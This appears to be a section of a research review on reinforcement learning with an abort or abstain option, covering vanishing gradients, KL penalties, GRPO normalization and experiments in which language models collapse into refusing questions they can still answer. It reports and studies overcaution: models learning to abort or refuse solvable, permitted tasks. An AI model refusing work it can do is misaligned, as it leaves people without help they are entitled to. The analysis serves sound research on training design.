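A group in which all eight runs abort produces no gradient, so the model learns nothing from it. If the model attempts a task 1% of the time, training needs about 13 groups, or roughly 100 runs, to get one group that contains an attempt. Groups without a gradient also occur when there is no abort option. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that all G runs in a group agree as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model passes. For p = 0.9 and G = 8, that is 43%. Without an abort option, only tasks that the model always fails or always passes produce no gradient at all, but with one, even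 a task that the model would pass nine times out of ten can produce almost none.

### How long the silence can last

An agent that faces a single decision repeatedly can still learn from a small gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that chooses repeatedly among a few actions with fixed average rewards. It proves that after t updates, no action's probability can have fallen faster than in proportion to 1/t, which is slow enough that the learner keeps trying every action forever. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that such a learner ends up with the best action at any constant learning rate. An agent that faced the same task forever would therefore eventually stop aborting it if it were worth attempting.

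Gradient training can take a long time to move away from an inferior action. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a learner with an unlucky start stayed close to one for about 8 million iterations. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) attributes such delays to self-trapping, in which bad alternatives reinforce the action that the learner already prefers. Suppose an agent aborts 90% of the time for a reward of 0.2. It tries a hopeless approach 9% of the time, which earns 0, and a sound approach 1% of the time, which earns 0.9 on average. Its average reward is 0.189, slightly less than the reward for aborting, so training reinforces aborting too. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the logit for aborting by 0.0099 and the logit for the sound approach by only 0.0071. The sound approach keeps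 becoming less likely relative to aborting until the agent rarely tries the hopeless one.

Unbiased updates also don't determine where a training run ends. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before updating. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, but *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) constructs a three-action problem in which the choice of baseline determines the result. With a faster variant called natural policy gradient, the baseline that minimizes noise can make the learner settle permanently on an inferior action, whatever the step size, while a noisier baseline guarantees that it finds the best one.

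*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved that a prompt's expected gradient vanishes as the standard deviation of its rewards goes to zero, even if the model could earn far more on that prompt. Three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark contained many prompts of this kind, and reinforcement learning barely improved the model's rewards on those prompts. The Adam optimizer didn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which other prompts still dominate. Higher learning rates and bonuses for varied output weren't enough either.

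Razin and colleagues noted that the outputs of language models are near-deterministic only in extreme cases. With an abort option, however, the gradient can vanish even when the wording varies, because differently worded runs that all end in an abort get the same reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers policies that can succeed, fail or take a safe fallback, and proves that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all outcomes except the dominant one. In the worst case, such a policy always takes the fallback.

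### Why the KL penalty doesn't pull the model back

Trainers commonly add a safeguard against extreme behavior. They penalize the model for moving away from its original version, using β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Che and colleagues proved that this safeguard fails for exactly the decision in question. If the logit for attempting started at v₀, the slope of the penalty is βσ'(v)(v − v₀). Combining this with the slope of the reward gives

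σ'(v) × [(p − a) − β(v − v₀)].

The factor σ'(v) multiplies both terms. As attempts become rare, the force that should restore them fades along with the reward's.

The penalty for aborting everything is also limited. If a model that originally answers 88% of questions stops answering completely, its KL divergence reaches only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, this lowers its reward by 0.02. In an example that Che and colleagues calibrated to public benchmark results, refusing everything beats the original behavior for any β below 0.116, and typical values lie between 0.001 and 0.05. A bonus for varied actions has the same weakness because its slope contains the same factor. Measuring the divergence in the other direction would work better, but standard training doesn't do this. That penalty grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero, so it keeps the rate above a floor roughly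 proportional to β.

### One decision shared by many tasks

The common factor explains why a silent model stays silent. It doesn't explain why a model would abort a task with p above a in the first place, since the slope for that task points toward attempting. Che and colleagues traced this to the other tasks in the training set. Within the class of models they analyzed, collapse requires three things:

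- Attempting everything earns less than aborting everything, which means that the average success rate is below a.
- Aborting is a discrete action, chosen or not chosen on each run.
- The tasks share a bounded readout. The same few parameters turn the model's confidence signal into a decision for every task, and the signal can't exceed fixed limits.

If any of these is absent, the collapse doesn't happen. If each task had its own independent logit, that logit would settle at v₀ + (p − a)/β, where the bracket in the formula above equals zero. With v₀ = 2, a = 0.8 and β = 0.01, the logit for a task with p = 0.9 settles at 12, and the model correctly attempts the task almost every time. For a task with p = 0.5, the logit settles at −28, and the model correctly almost never attempts it. In a simulation of independent decisions with β = 0.001, the model followed Chow's rule at every point the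 researchers checked and answered 25.9% of questions, the same share as the best possible policy.

Now suppose the tasks share one adjustable logit. Let 80% of them be hard, with a success rate of 0.25, and 20% easy, with a rate of 0.95, and let the abort reward be 0.82 (a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers). The hard tasks push the logit down with a strength of 0.8 × 0.57, or about 0.45, while the easy ones push it up with a strength of 0.2 × 0.13, or about 0.026. The downward push is about 17 times as strong, so the logit falls and the model begins to abort the easy tasks too.

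A readout that also uses the confidence signal could learn to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Once attempts are rare, training raises the overall attempt rate only when the model attempts easy tasks about 17 times as often as hard ones. But the updates that teach it to separate them also contain σ'(v), so this learning slows as attempts disappear. Che and colleagues proved that the weight on a bounded signal grows only logarithmically with training time, so the time the model needs to start attempting tasks again rises exponentially with the weight required. In one simulation with a weak confidence signal, the model still answered nothing after 10 million time units. A version with an unbounded signal had started answering again by about 10,000.

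A trainer who watched only the average reward would see progress during the collapse. In the example, attempting every task earns 0.39 on average, aborting every task earns 0.818, and the best policy, which attempts only the easy tasks, earns 0.845. A model that collapses completely therefore gets 94% of the available improvement, and the remaining 6% is the entire gain from attempting the tasks it can do. Che and colleagues measured rewards on a scale where an abort scores zero, and proved that the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero like 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. The rise slows because each update lowers v in proportion to the attempt probability. As attempts become rarer, the updates shrink and the reward curve flattens, as it would if training had converged.

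Gradient training can silence solvable tasks only when the abort reward is high relative to the model's average success rate. One set of simulations used an equal mix of questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time and 20% of the time, for an average of 55%. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the best policy would answer between 3.5% and 46.9% of the questions, depending on how well the confidence signal distinguishes the two kinds, but the trained model answered none in any of these cases. With a penalty of 1, which corresponds to an abort reward of 0.5, the average success rate is above the 50% threshold for answering, and the model kept answering.

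Practice could prevent the collapse if it raised the model's average success rate above *a* quickly enough. But the model only practices on the tasks it attempts. When Che and colleagues let accuracy improve in a simulation, the average success rate had risen by only 0.005 when the collapse came. It needed to rise by 0.27 to remove the pressure to abort.

*Honesty Is a Race* measures how far real language models share such decisions across tasks. In one experiment, models judge whether a program is buggy. Answering "correct" always earns a small fixed reward, like an abort. Answering "buggy" earns a reward only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, so it earns nothing on a correct program. The researchers compared how far updates from correct programs and updates from other buggy programs move the verdict on a buggy program. The ratio was 0.89 for one model and 0.99 for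 another, where 1 would mean the source of the update makes no difference.

In a single run, the researchers also removed the correct programs from training. After ten steps, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when training included both kinds. Training on buggy programs also changed its verdicts on correct ones, and by step 30 it called every correct program buggy. The researchers had first trained these models to begin each answer with the verdict, which may have made the verdicts unusually uniform.

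The problem also occurs without aborting. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that agents can get stuck on a series of plateaus when they control their own training data and share parameters across tasks. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that similar coupling between problems causes a collapse in models that reward themselves.

### How group normalization changes the abort reward

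Standard GRPO has a biased gradient, contrary to what the objection assumed, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the actions sampled in that group. Che and colleagues found that this division changes the reward rule itself once attempts are rare.

In a group with one attempt and seven aborts, a passing attempt's reward exceeds the group's average by 7(1 − a)/8, and the standard deviation is √7(1 − a)/8. Dividing the first by the second cancels 1 − a and leaves an advantage of √7, or 2.65. If the attempt fails, a cancels in the same way and the advantage is −2.65. Because the abort reward a no longer affects the advantage, the average push toward attempting is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if the success rate p exceeds one half. In the notation of question answering, any penalty for wrong answers acts like a penalty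 of 1.

With a high abort reward, this makes the model less cautious. If a = 0.82, training pushes the model to attempt tasks that it passes between 50% and 82% of the time, which it should abort under the designed rule. But when attempts are common, training pushes the model to abort those tasks. The attempt probability therefore settles at an intermediate level on the order of 1/G, which depends more on the group size than on the penalty.

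With a low abort reward, the same distortion reinforces needless aborting. For example, with a = 0.2, the agent should attempt a task with p = 0.4. If four of the eight runs are attempts, their advantages add up to +0.65 on average, and training encourages attempting. If only one run is an attempt, its average advantage is −0.53, and training discourages attempting, whereas an unbiased gradient would still encourage it. So if attempts on this task become rare for any reason, normalized updates make them even rarer.

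Normalization also makes a tiny difference in reward between an abort and a failure count as much as a large one. This may help explain a result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), where setting the abstention reward slightly above the reward for a wrong answer abruptly cut the share of questions answered.

Before attempts become rare, the effect of dividing advantages by the standard deviation depends on the details. *Honesty Is a Race* calculates that the division would lower the reward at which one of its models keeps attempting, because groups whose attempts all succeed get unusually large updates. Its experiments left out the division, so they didn't test this prediction.

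Many trainers discard groups in which all rewards agree and sample new ones until the batch is full. Che and colleagues proved that this doesn't change the average update per run, even though it fills the batch with informative groups. At an attempt probability of 1%, the trainer generates about 13 groups for every one it keeps, so the average update is about 13 times larger but uses 13 times as many runs. If the remaining groups favor aborting, the model collapses in fewer updates but after the same amount of computation. The KL penalty also becomes weaker, because it acts once per update and each update now uses more runs. At an attempt probability of 0.1%, it weakens by a factor of about 125. In practice, trainers cap the number of new samples, so a model that aborts almost everything can't fill a batch and training stalls.

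A trainer could instead use the runs on different tasks. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* notes that task selection can only move compute to tasks where a gradient already exists, which means moving it away from the tasks that the agent aborts.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, collections of short factual questions that a program can grade.

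Their first experiments kept the language model fixed and trained only the four parameters of a small decision rule on top of it. This let them calculate the average update exactly and compare it with the theory. In theory, with normalization, the push toward abstaining should change behavior when the answer rate falls below about 1/G, where G is the group size. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered this threshold by a factor of 3.79, compared with a predicted factor of about 4. Below the threshold, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9 at every answer rate tested.

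They then trained the whole model. It had to begin each response with one of two symbols, "answer" or "refuse", and a refusal ended the run, so they could read the exact answer probability for each question. They set the threshold at 0.82, as in the example above. In the training mixture, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right between 15% and 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. They subtracted the average reward of the other runs in the group from each run's reward and didn't divide by the standard deviation. This gives an unbiased gradient, so the experiment also tests the objection directly.

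In all three repetitions, the smaller model's probability of answering collapsed. On 500 high-accuracy questions that the researchers had kept out of training, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten update steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet the model could still solve these questions when the researchers forced it to answer, with an average accuracy of 94% to 97%. They forced 256 answers per question at several points in training. Depending on the repetition, the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate stayed above the threshold at every check for 432 to 461 of the 500 questions.

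The questions' own rewards can't explain the fall. When the answer probability is close to 1, their gradient is small, and for questions with a success rate above the threshold it points toward answering. To find the cause, Che and colleagues repeated each run with the reward advantages of the low-accuracy questions set to zero, keeping those questions' KL penalty and using the same random numbers. The median answer probability on the 500 questions then stayed at 1.000 at every measurement in all three repetitions. This is strong evidence that the rewards on the hard questions led the model to stop answering the easy ones.

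At the end of the collapsed runs, the researchers measured the gradients on a fixed batch of questions. As the formula predicts, both gradients had vanished. The size of the reward gradient was 0, and that of the KL penalty's gradient was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the size of the reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

The larger model was more cautious from the beginning. With the option to abstain, it answered 51% of its answerable questions, compared with 91% without it. It collapsed anyway within ten steps, while the control's median answer probability rose from 0.56 to 0.93 over the same period and then to 1.000. The collapsed model stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, reaching a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65, so it still refused a substantial minority of the questions.

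The recovery fits the theory that the silence is long but not permanent. However, it comes from a single run, and the smaller model showed no recovery within 8,000 steps. The training runs in *Honesty Is a Race* lasted between 30 and 200 steps, so training of that length would have ended long before the recovery.

Grading errors don't account for the results. The researchers rechecked 3,600 answers by hand and found that most of the grading program's errors were correct answers it had rejected. Correcting for this raised the success rate on the hard questions from about 23% to between 30% and 35%, which leaves the average for the mixture far below the threshold.

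It is much less certain how often ordinary training would meet these conditions. Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering everything would earn less than abstaining, and used a threshold far above the small abort rewards a trainer might choose for agents. With an abort reward of 0.1, the same pressure would arise only if the average success rate were below 10%. That could happen with a collection of very hard or broken tasks, but not with an easier one. Che and colleagues also point to a factual benchmark on which, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at its launch in 2025. Reading this as a sign that training would push those models toward abstaining requires assuming that their refusals follow a sharp confidence threshold.

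Both models belong to one family and answered short questions. The proof doesn't cover a standard language model that uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer. The experiments do cover that case, but only with a single decision at the first word. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals in free text. In their proposed repair, the model always answers in training and reports its confidence, so it doesn't have to decide whether to answer.

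A software agent, by contrast, can abort at any point in a long run. If it has a 3% chance of aborting at each of 80 steps, it completes only about 9% of its runs, even though it favors continuing at every step. The updates might then restore the attempts or eliminate them, depending on how the decisions at different steps share parameters. An experiment with one decision per question can't measure this effect.

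## Training experiments in which models may abstain

In Che and colleagues' experiments, abstaining on everything earned a higher reward than answering everything. As a model improves with practice during a run, answering can become the better option. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov studied when this happens, and their simplest experiment uses grade-school mathematics.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. Answering and abstaining therefore had the same average reward at λ = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34, which is equivalent to an abort reward of 0.70. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of this value and tested the resulting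 models on 500 new problems. The untrained model abstained on 2% of these problems.

| Penalty, relative to break-even | Equivalent abort reward | Runs | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 times | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

The last row shows the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the model abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight. Eight successes don't prove that a problem's success rate is above the 0.90 needed here, since a problem with a rate of 0.80 would produce them 17% of the time. But it is hard to believe that none of these problems had a rate above 0.90. Che and colleagues' 256 forced answers per question are stronger evidence on this point.

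The initial success rate did not decide the outcome of the run at 1.25 times break-even. The model started at 0.70, below the 0.75 it needed, but it kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 0.75 within 40 steps. At four times break-even, accuracy rose to 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, short of the required 0.90. The model had stopped answering by step 80 in the first run and by step 50 in the second.

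These models made little distinction between problems. At the low penalties, they still answered most problems on which abstaining would have earned more reward. The run at 1.25 times break-even was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the model had solved at most five times in eight before training and on 1% of the rest.

### A race between disappearing and improving attempts

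The general comparison in *Honesty Is a Race* is between pr/b and 1, where p is the success rate, r is the reward for a successful attempt, and b is the reward an option gives without any check. Dividing both rewards by r makes the reward for success 1 and the reward for the unchecked option a = b/r, so pr/b equals p/a.

Suppose that k of the eight runs in a group are aborts, that an attempt earns an average reward of p and an abort earns a, and that training subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The average advantage is then (k/8)(p − a) for an attempt and ((8 − k)/8)(a − p) for an abort. Any group that contains both therefore favors attempts if p > a and aborts if p < a.

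If the success rate p were fixed, attempts would therefore die out whenever p was below a. But training also reinforces the reasoning that led to successful attempts, so p can rise. The model recovers if p rises above a while attempts are still common, but if attempts run out first, it has none left to learn from.

To test whether improvement saves a run, Bottman and Oblomkov used a logic task. The model receives some facts, some rules and a goal, and decides whether the goal follows. To claim that it doesn't, the model must list every fact that does follow, and a checker verifies the list. Claiming that the goal follows earns 0.6 even without a proof. If the goal doesn't follow, this claim is a bluff, which stands in for an abort.

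The control runs replaced the checker with a random reward. Each attempt received the reward with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the list was correct. At the start of training, the average reward for an attempt was therefore the same as with the checker, but in the control runs it did not increase as the model got better at the task.

Nine matched pairs of runs started with p/a between 0.80 and 0.95. All nine lottery runs collapsed, meaning that the model attempted at most 20% of the test problems on which the goal didn't follow. Five of the nine checker runs survived, meaning that the model attempted at least 60% of these problems. Two others collapsed, and two ended in between. If the checker made no difference, a gap in survival this large would arise about 1.5% of the time. The lottery doesn't cause collapse by itself, since the models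 in lottery runs that started with p/a at 1.07 and 3.0 kept attempting problems.

The margin for rescue was narrow. With p/a at 0.95, all four checked runs fell to 6–48% before recovering to 68–85% by step 160. At 0.80, every run collapsed. On a harder version of the task, with p/a at 0.92, three checked runs fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47% by step 160. Before those three runs finished, the researchers had recorded a prediction, based on a mathematical model of the race, that each had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving.

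Near the threshold, chance also affects whether a run survives. Two checked runs with p/a at 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps, and the one that later survived fell further at first, so a trainer watching the early curves would probably have expected the wrong run to survive. All these runs used versions of one 3-billion-parameter model on an artificial task, so the width of the margin may differ in other settings.

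### Telling improvement from selection

A model's success rate among attempts can rise without the model improving if it stops attempting the tasks it fails. Bottman and Oblomkov could distinguish this from improvement because they had sampled the starting model 16 times on each of 1,000 training problems.

In the last ten steps of the four checked runs at 0.95, 89.8% of attempts on these problems passed. The starting model had passed 77.3% of its attempts overall and 78.4% on the problems the trained models still attempted. Selection therefore explains about 1 point of the 12-point rise, and improvement about 11.

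In the lottery runs, selection explains the whole rise in the success rate. Between steps 61 and 80, when attempts had become rare, the checker would have accepted 84% to 87% of them, up from 77% originally. But the starting model had passed 85% to 95% of its attempts on those same problems. The trained models were no better than before and had stopped attempting the harder problems. Without the starting model's results, a trainer could have mistaken the rising success rate for improvement.

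The collapsed models still represented the right answer internally. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the starting model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a problem. They applied this classifier unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one problem whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

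### Runs that fall before they rise

Attempts can become less frequent at first even when they earn more reward than the alternative. This happened in the bug-finding task described earlier, where a verdict of "correct" always earns a reward. The table shows single runs of one 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct.

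| p/a at the start | Lowest share of buggy programs called buggy | Share at step 100 | Correct programs called correct at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.0 | no fall | 93% | 45% |

The early fall comes from updates on correct programs, which also change the model's verdict on buggy ones. These updates fade once the model calls nearly all the correct programs correct. Attempts on buggy programs can then recover if enough of those attempts remain. Broken tasks could have the same effect on an agent that is allowed to abort. The agent should abort these tasks, but it may learn to do so before it learns to tell them apart from sound ones.

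At 1.25, a trainer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that attempts had collapsed, but the model was attempting again by step 80. At 3.0, attempts increased from the start, but the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy. Lowering the reward for the unchecked option therefore helps keep the model attempting, but lowering it too far makes the model also attempt where it shouldn't.

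### Search agents that refuse

In the experiments above, collapse required an abort reward close to or above the success rate. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed a collapse at a reward of 0.05 in *To Answer or to Abstain*. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, answers questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It can search for up to 20 turns before giving an answer or replying "not enough information". A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed amount. They trained two versions, one from the original model and one first fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

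| Refusal reward | Original model: refused | Original model: correct | Fine-tuned model: refused | Fine-tuned model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.40 | – | – | 33.8% | 46.9% |
| 0.60 | – | – | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 0.80 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% |

A reward of 0.05 should make refusing worthwhile only on questions with a success rate below 5%. The original model's success rate may have started that low, because it had no practice with the search tool. Zhang and colleagues don't report its initial accuracy, so nobody can check this from their results. The fine-tuned model answered 53% of the test questions correctly before reinforcement learning began.

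Zhang and colleagues' method of computing updates probably contributed. They divided each run's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which makes a refusal's tiny lead over a wrong answer count as much as a large one. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and refuses in 8 of its 16 runs. Attempting earns an average reward of 0.10, twice the reward for refusing. But there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case each refusal gets an advantage of +1 and each attempt gets −1. Averaged over all outcomes, the eight attempts' advantages add up to about −2.5, so training favors refusing. With this mix of runs, it favors attempting only if the success rate is above about 18%.

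This would also explain why the original model collapsed at every positive reward that Zhang and colleagues tried. The fine-tuned model received the same kind of updates, but its higher success rate made groups without a correct answer rarer. It also had no initial tendency to refuse. Low initial success is a plausible cause of the collapse, but because the models differed in both respects, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The agents also earned a separate reward for citing the right documents, and training had no KL penalty, so the refusal reward wasn't the only influence on their behavior.

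The fine-tuned model avoided collapse but still seems to have refused too often at the lowest positive refusal reward, 0.20. It refused 22.7 percentage points more questions than at a reward of 0 and answered 6.4 points fewer correctly. If the model trained without a refusal reward is a fair guide to what it could have done, it would have answered about 28% of those extra questions correctly, and refusing earns more reward than answering only when that rate is below 20%. At a reward of 0.80, only 75% of its answers were right, so it answered some questions that it should have refused.

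Models can also learn to refuse too often when the trainer rewards only justified refusals. In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues mixed unanswerable questions into training and kept the ordinary reward for correct responses. With 30% unanswerable questions, the original model refused 52.2% of the ordinary test questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The fine-tuned model refused only 1.8%, so the outcome again depended heavily on which model they started with.

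### Selective abstention without collapse

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models under penalties from 0 to 20, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Most of their models learned to abstain selectively. One set of experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy, and the rest were hard because they contained nested conditional statements.

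With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. Wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle.

Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary jump as the model learning where to abstain. *Honesty Is a Race* suggests that the remaining attempts may have improved in time to reverse the decline. The large batches would have helped, because each step used 2,048 runs, about 1,365 of them on easy puzzles. Even with 97% abstentions, about 40 attempts at easy puzzles would have remained per step, compared with about four if the batch had been a tenth as large.

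The models that didn't collapse still abstained on some puzzles they could probably solve. On one puzzle that Mohamadi and colleagues describe, the model trained without a penalty was right every time. The model trained with a penalty of 10 solved it in 28.1% of runs and abstained in the other 71.9%. It was right whenever it answered, but that doesn't prove that the other runs would have succeeded, because it may have abstained when its reasoning had gone badly. The researchers chose this puzzle as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

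On harder mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model didn't collapse at any penalty up to 10. Abstentions rose from 0.1% without a penalty to 6% at a penalty of 1, 13% at 5 and 34% at 10. Over the same range, correct answers fell from 88% to 63% and wrong answers from 11% to 3%. Before these runs, a short period of training had taught the model the required answer format, so it lost few early attempts to formatting errors.

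In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used lower thresholds. They trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value for abstaining. An abstention reward of x on this scale is equivalent to an abort reward of (1 + x)/2. Before training, and without an option to abstain, IBM's Granite model answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and a Qwen model answered 67.5% correctly.

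| Abstention reward | Equivalent abort reward | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions rose sharply when the abort reward exceeded its initial accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above every abort reward in the table, and it kept answering more than half of the questions. Granite probably abstained too often at the highest reward. At the next-highest reward, it answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, more than the 65% that would have made answering worthwhile at the highest reward. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so the 71% is based on roughly 21 answers.

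Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent it from abstaining too often. Jha and colleagues first taught Granite to say "I don't know" on mathematics problems it had got wrong, and then trained it with various abstention rewards. With a reward of 0.25, the model abstained on 44% of the test problems, and with a reward of 0.50, on 96%. The fine-tuning had apparently damaged its ability as well. In the run with the smallest abstention reward, the model answered nearly everything, but only about 27% of its answers were right, whereas the original model had solved 49.6% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned a model only on successful searches, and it never refused.

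The same procedure gave a different result on the medical questions. With an abort reward of 0.55, Granite afterwards abstained on only 5% of them, although its accuracy was below 50%. Comparing average success with the abort reward would have led one to expect a collapse into abstention.

### What separates the two outcomes

The table compares the runs in which a model received a fixed reward for abstaining and had no earlier training in abstention. The percentages in parentheses are the shares of test questions on which the model abstained. For the island puzzles and MATH, the success rate is that of a model trained without a penalty, because the study doesn't report the starting rates.

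| Model and task | Success rate | Highest abort reward without collapse | Lowest abort reward with collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, grade-school mathematics | 0.70 | 0.75 (6%) | 0.90 (99%) |
| Granite 2B, medical questions | 0.47 | 0.50 (78%) | 0.65 (100%) |
| Qwen3 4B, medical questions | 0.68 | 0.65 (41%) | none tested |
| Qwen3 1.7B, island puzzles | 0.84 | 0.91 (10% of easy puzzles) | 0.95 (all) |
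| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 0.88 | 0.91 (34%) | none tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B, search, original | not reported | 0 (2%) | 0.05 (99.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, search, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.80 (44%) | none found |

As the race predicts, the models in the first five rows avoided collapse at abort rewards up to slightly above their success rate, and collapsed only at higher rewards.

The fine-tuned search agent is the clearest exception. Its initial success rate of 0.53 was far below the highest refusal reward of 0.80, yet it answered more than half of the questions. It could look at the search results before deciding whether to answer, which may have helped it separate easy questions from hard ones, whereas the model in Che and colleagues' experiments had to decide with its first word. Dividing by the standard deviation may also have prevented a complete collapse, because it moves the effective threshold to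 one half once answers are rare. The study didn't test either explanation.

Two related methods do not use a high fixed threshold. TruthRL uses a threshold of one half, and TIAR, according to *Honesty Is a Race*, bases the abstention reward on the model's own sampled accuracy.

### Models that abstain too little

Models that haven't been trained with a reward for abstaining tend to abstain too rarely. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer and let them say "I don't know". On grade-school mathematics, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with a penalty of 100, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any of the five penalty conditions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The penalty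 had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100.

The over-persistence that Chen and colleagues measured in coding agents is a similar fault, and some reward for aborting could correct it.

A model that rarely abstains before training can still learn to abstain often if training rewards it. The grade-school mathematics model went from abstaining on 2% of problems to at least 99% within 100 steps. But if a model almost never abstains, training may have no abstentions to reinforce. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the mathematics problems in Jha and colleagues' study, so about one in 400 groups of eight runs would contain an abstention. After training with an abort reward of 0.375, it didn't abstain at all. Its accuracy was above that reward, so answering was also the better choice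 on average.

None of these experiments trained a coding agent that could abort. The bug-finding models give a single verdict on a short function and have no abort action. The search agent is closer to a software agent because it works through many steps before stopping. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how it answers the questions it refused when it is forced to answer them, so readers can't tell from their results how many it would have answered correctly.

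## Estimating success on aborted tasks from records

If only the logs of a finished training run remain, a trainer can no longer make the agent attempt the tasks it aborted, and has to estimate how it would have done from its other attempts. Economists and statisticians have tried to solve the same problem for decisions by judges, lenders and doctors. Most of their methods also apply to agents and fail under the same conditions.

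Scoring only the attempted tasks distorts the estimate of the agent's success rate, which in the earlier example is 80% on the 700 tasks it attempted but would be 62% on all 1,000. It also biases a model that the trainer fits to predict success from a task's features. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model estimates the chance of an outcome among the cases that a decision-maker chose to act on, which can differ from the chance among all cases with the same features. A trainer who instead counts every aborted task as infeasible underestimates the agent's success, because it would have passed 60 of the 300 it aborted.

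These errors can lead to a bad choice of abort reward. In most of the training experiments above, models collapsed only when the abort reward exceeded their success rate. A trainer who measures an 80% success rate might therefore consider an abort reward of 0.7 safe. But attempting every task would earn 0.62 on average, so aborting every task would earn more. This is one of Che and colleagues' three conditions for collapse.

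### What the records prove by themselves

The records alone place the true success rate between 56% and 86%. This range is as wide as the share of aborted tasks, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

The range is narrower if the trainer only wants to evaluate a new policy that would attempt some of the aborted tasks. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes a company that wanted to compare an algorithm with its loan officers. The company could check cases in which the algorithm was stricter, because it had repayment records for everyone the officers had approved. The only uncertain cases were applicants whom the officers had rejected and the algorithm would accept. Similarly, if a new policy would attempt 100 of the 300 aborted tasks, only those 100 results are unknown. If it would attempt only some of the tasks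 that the present policy attempts, the trainer already has all the results.

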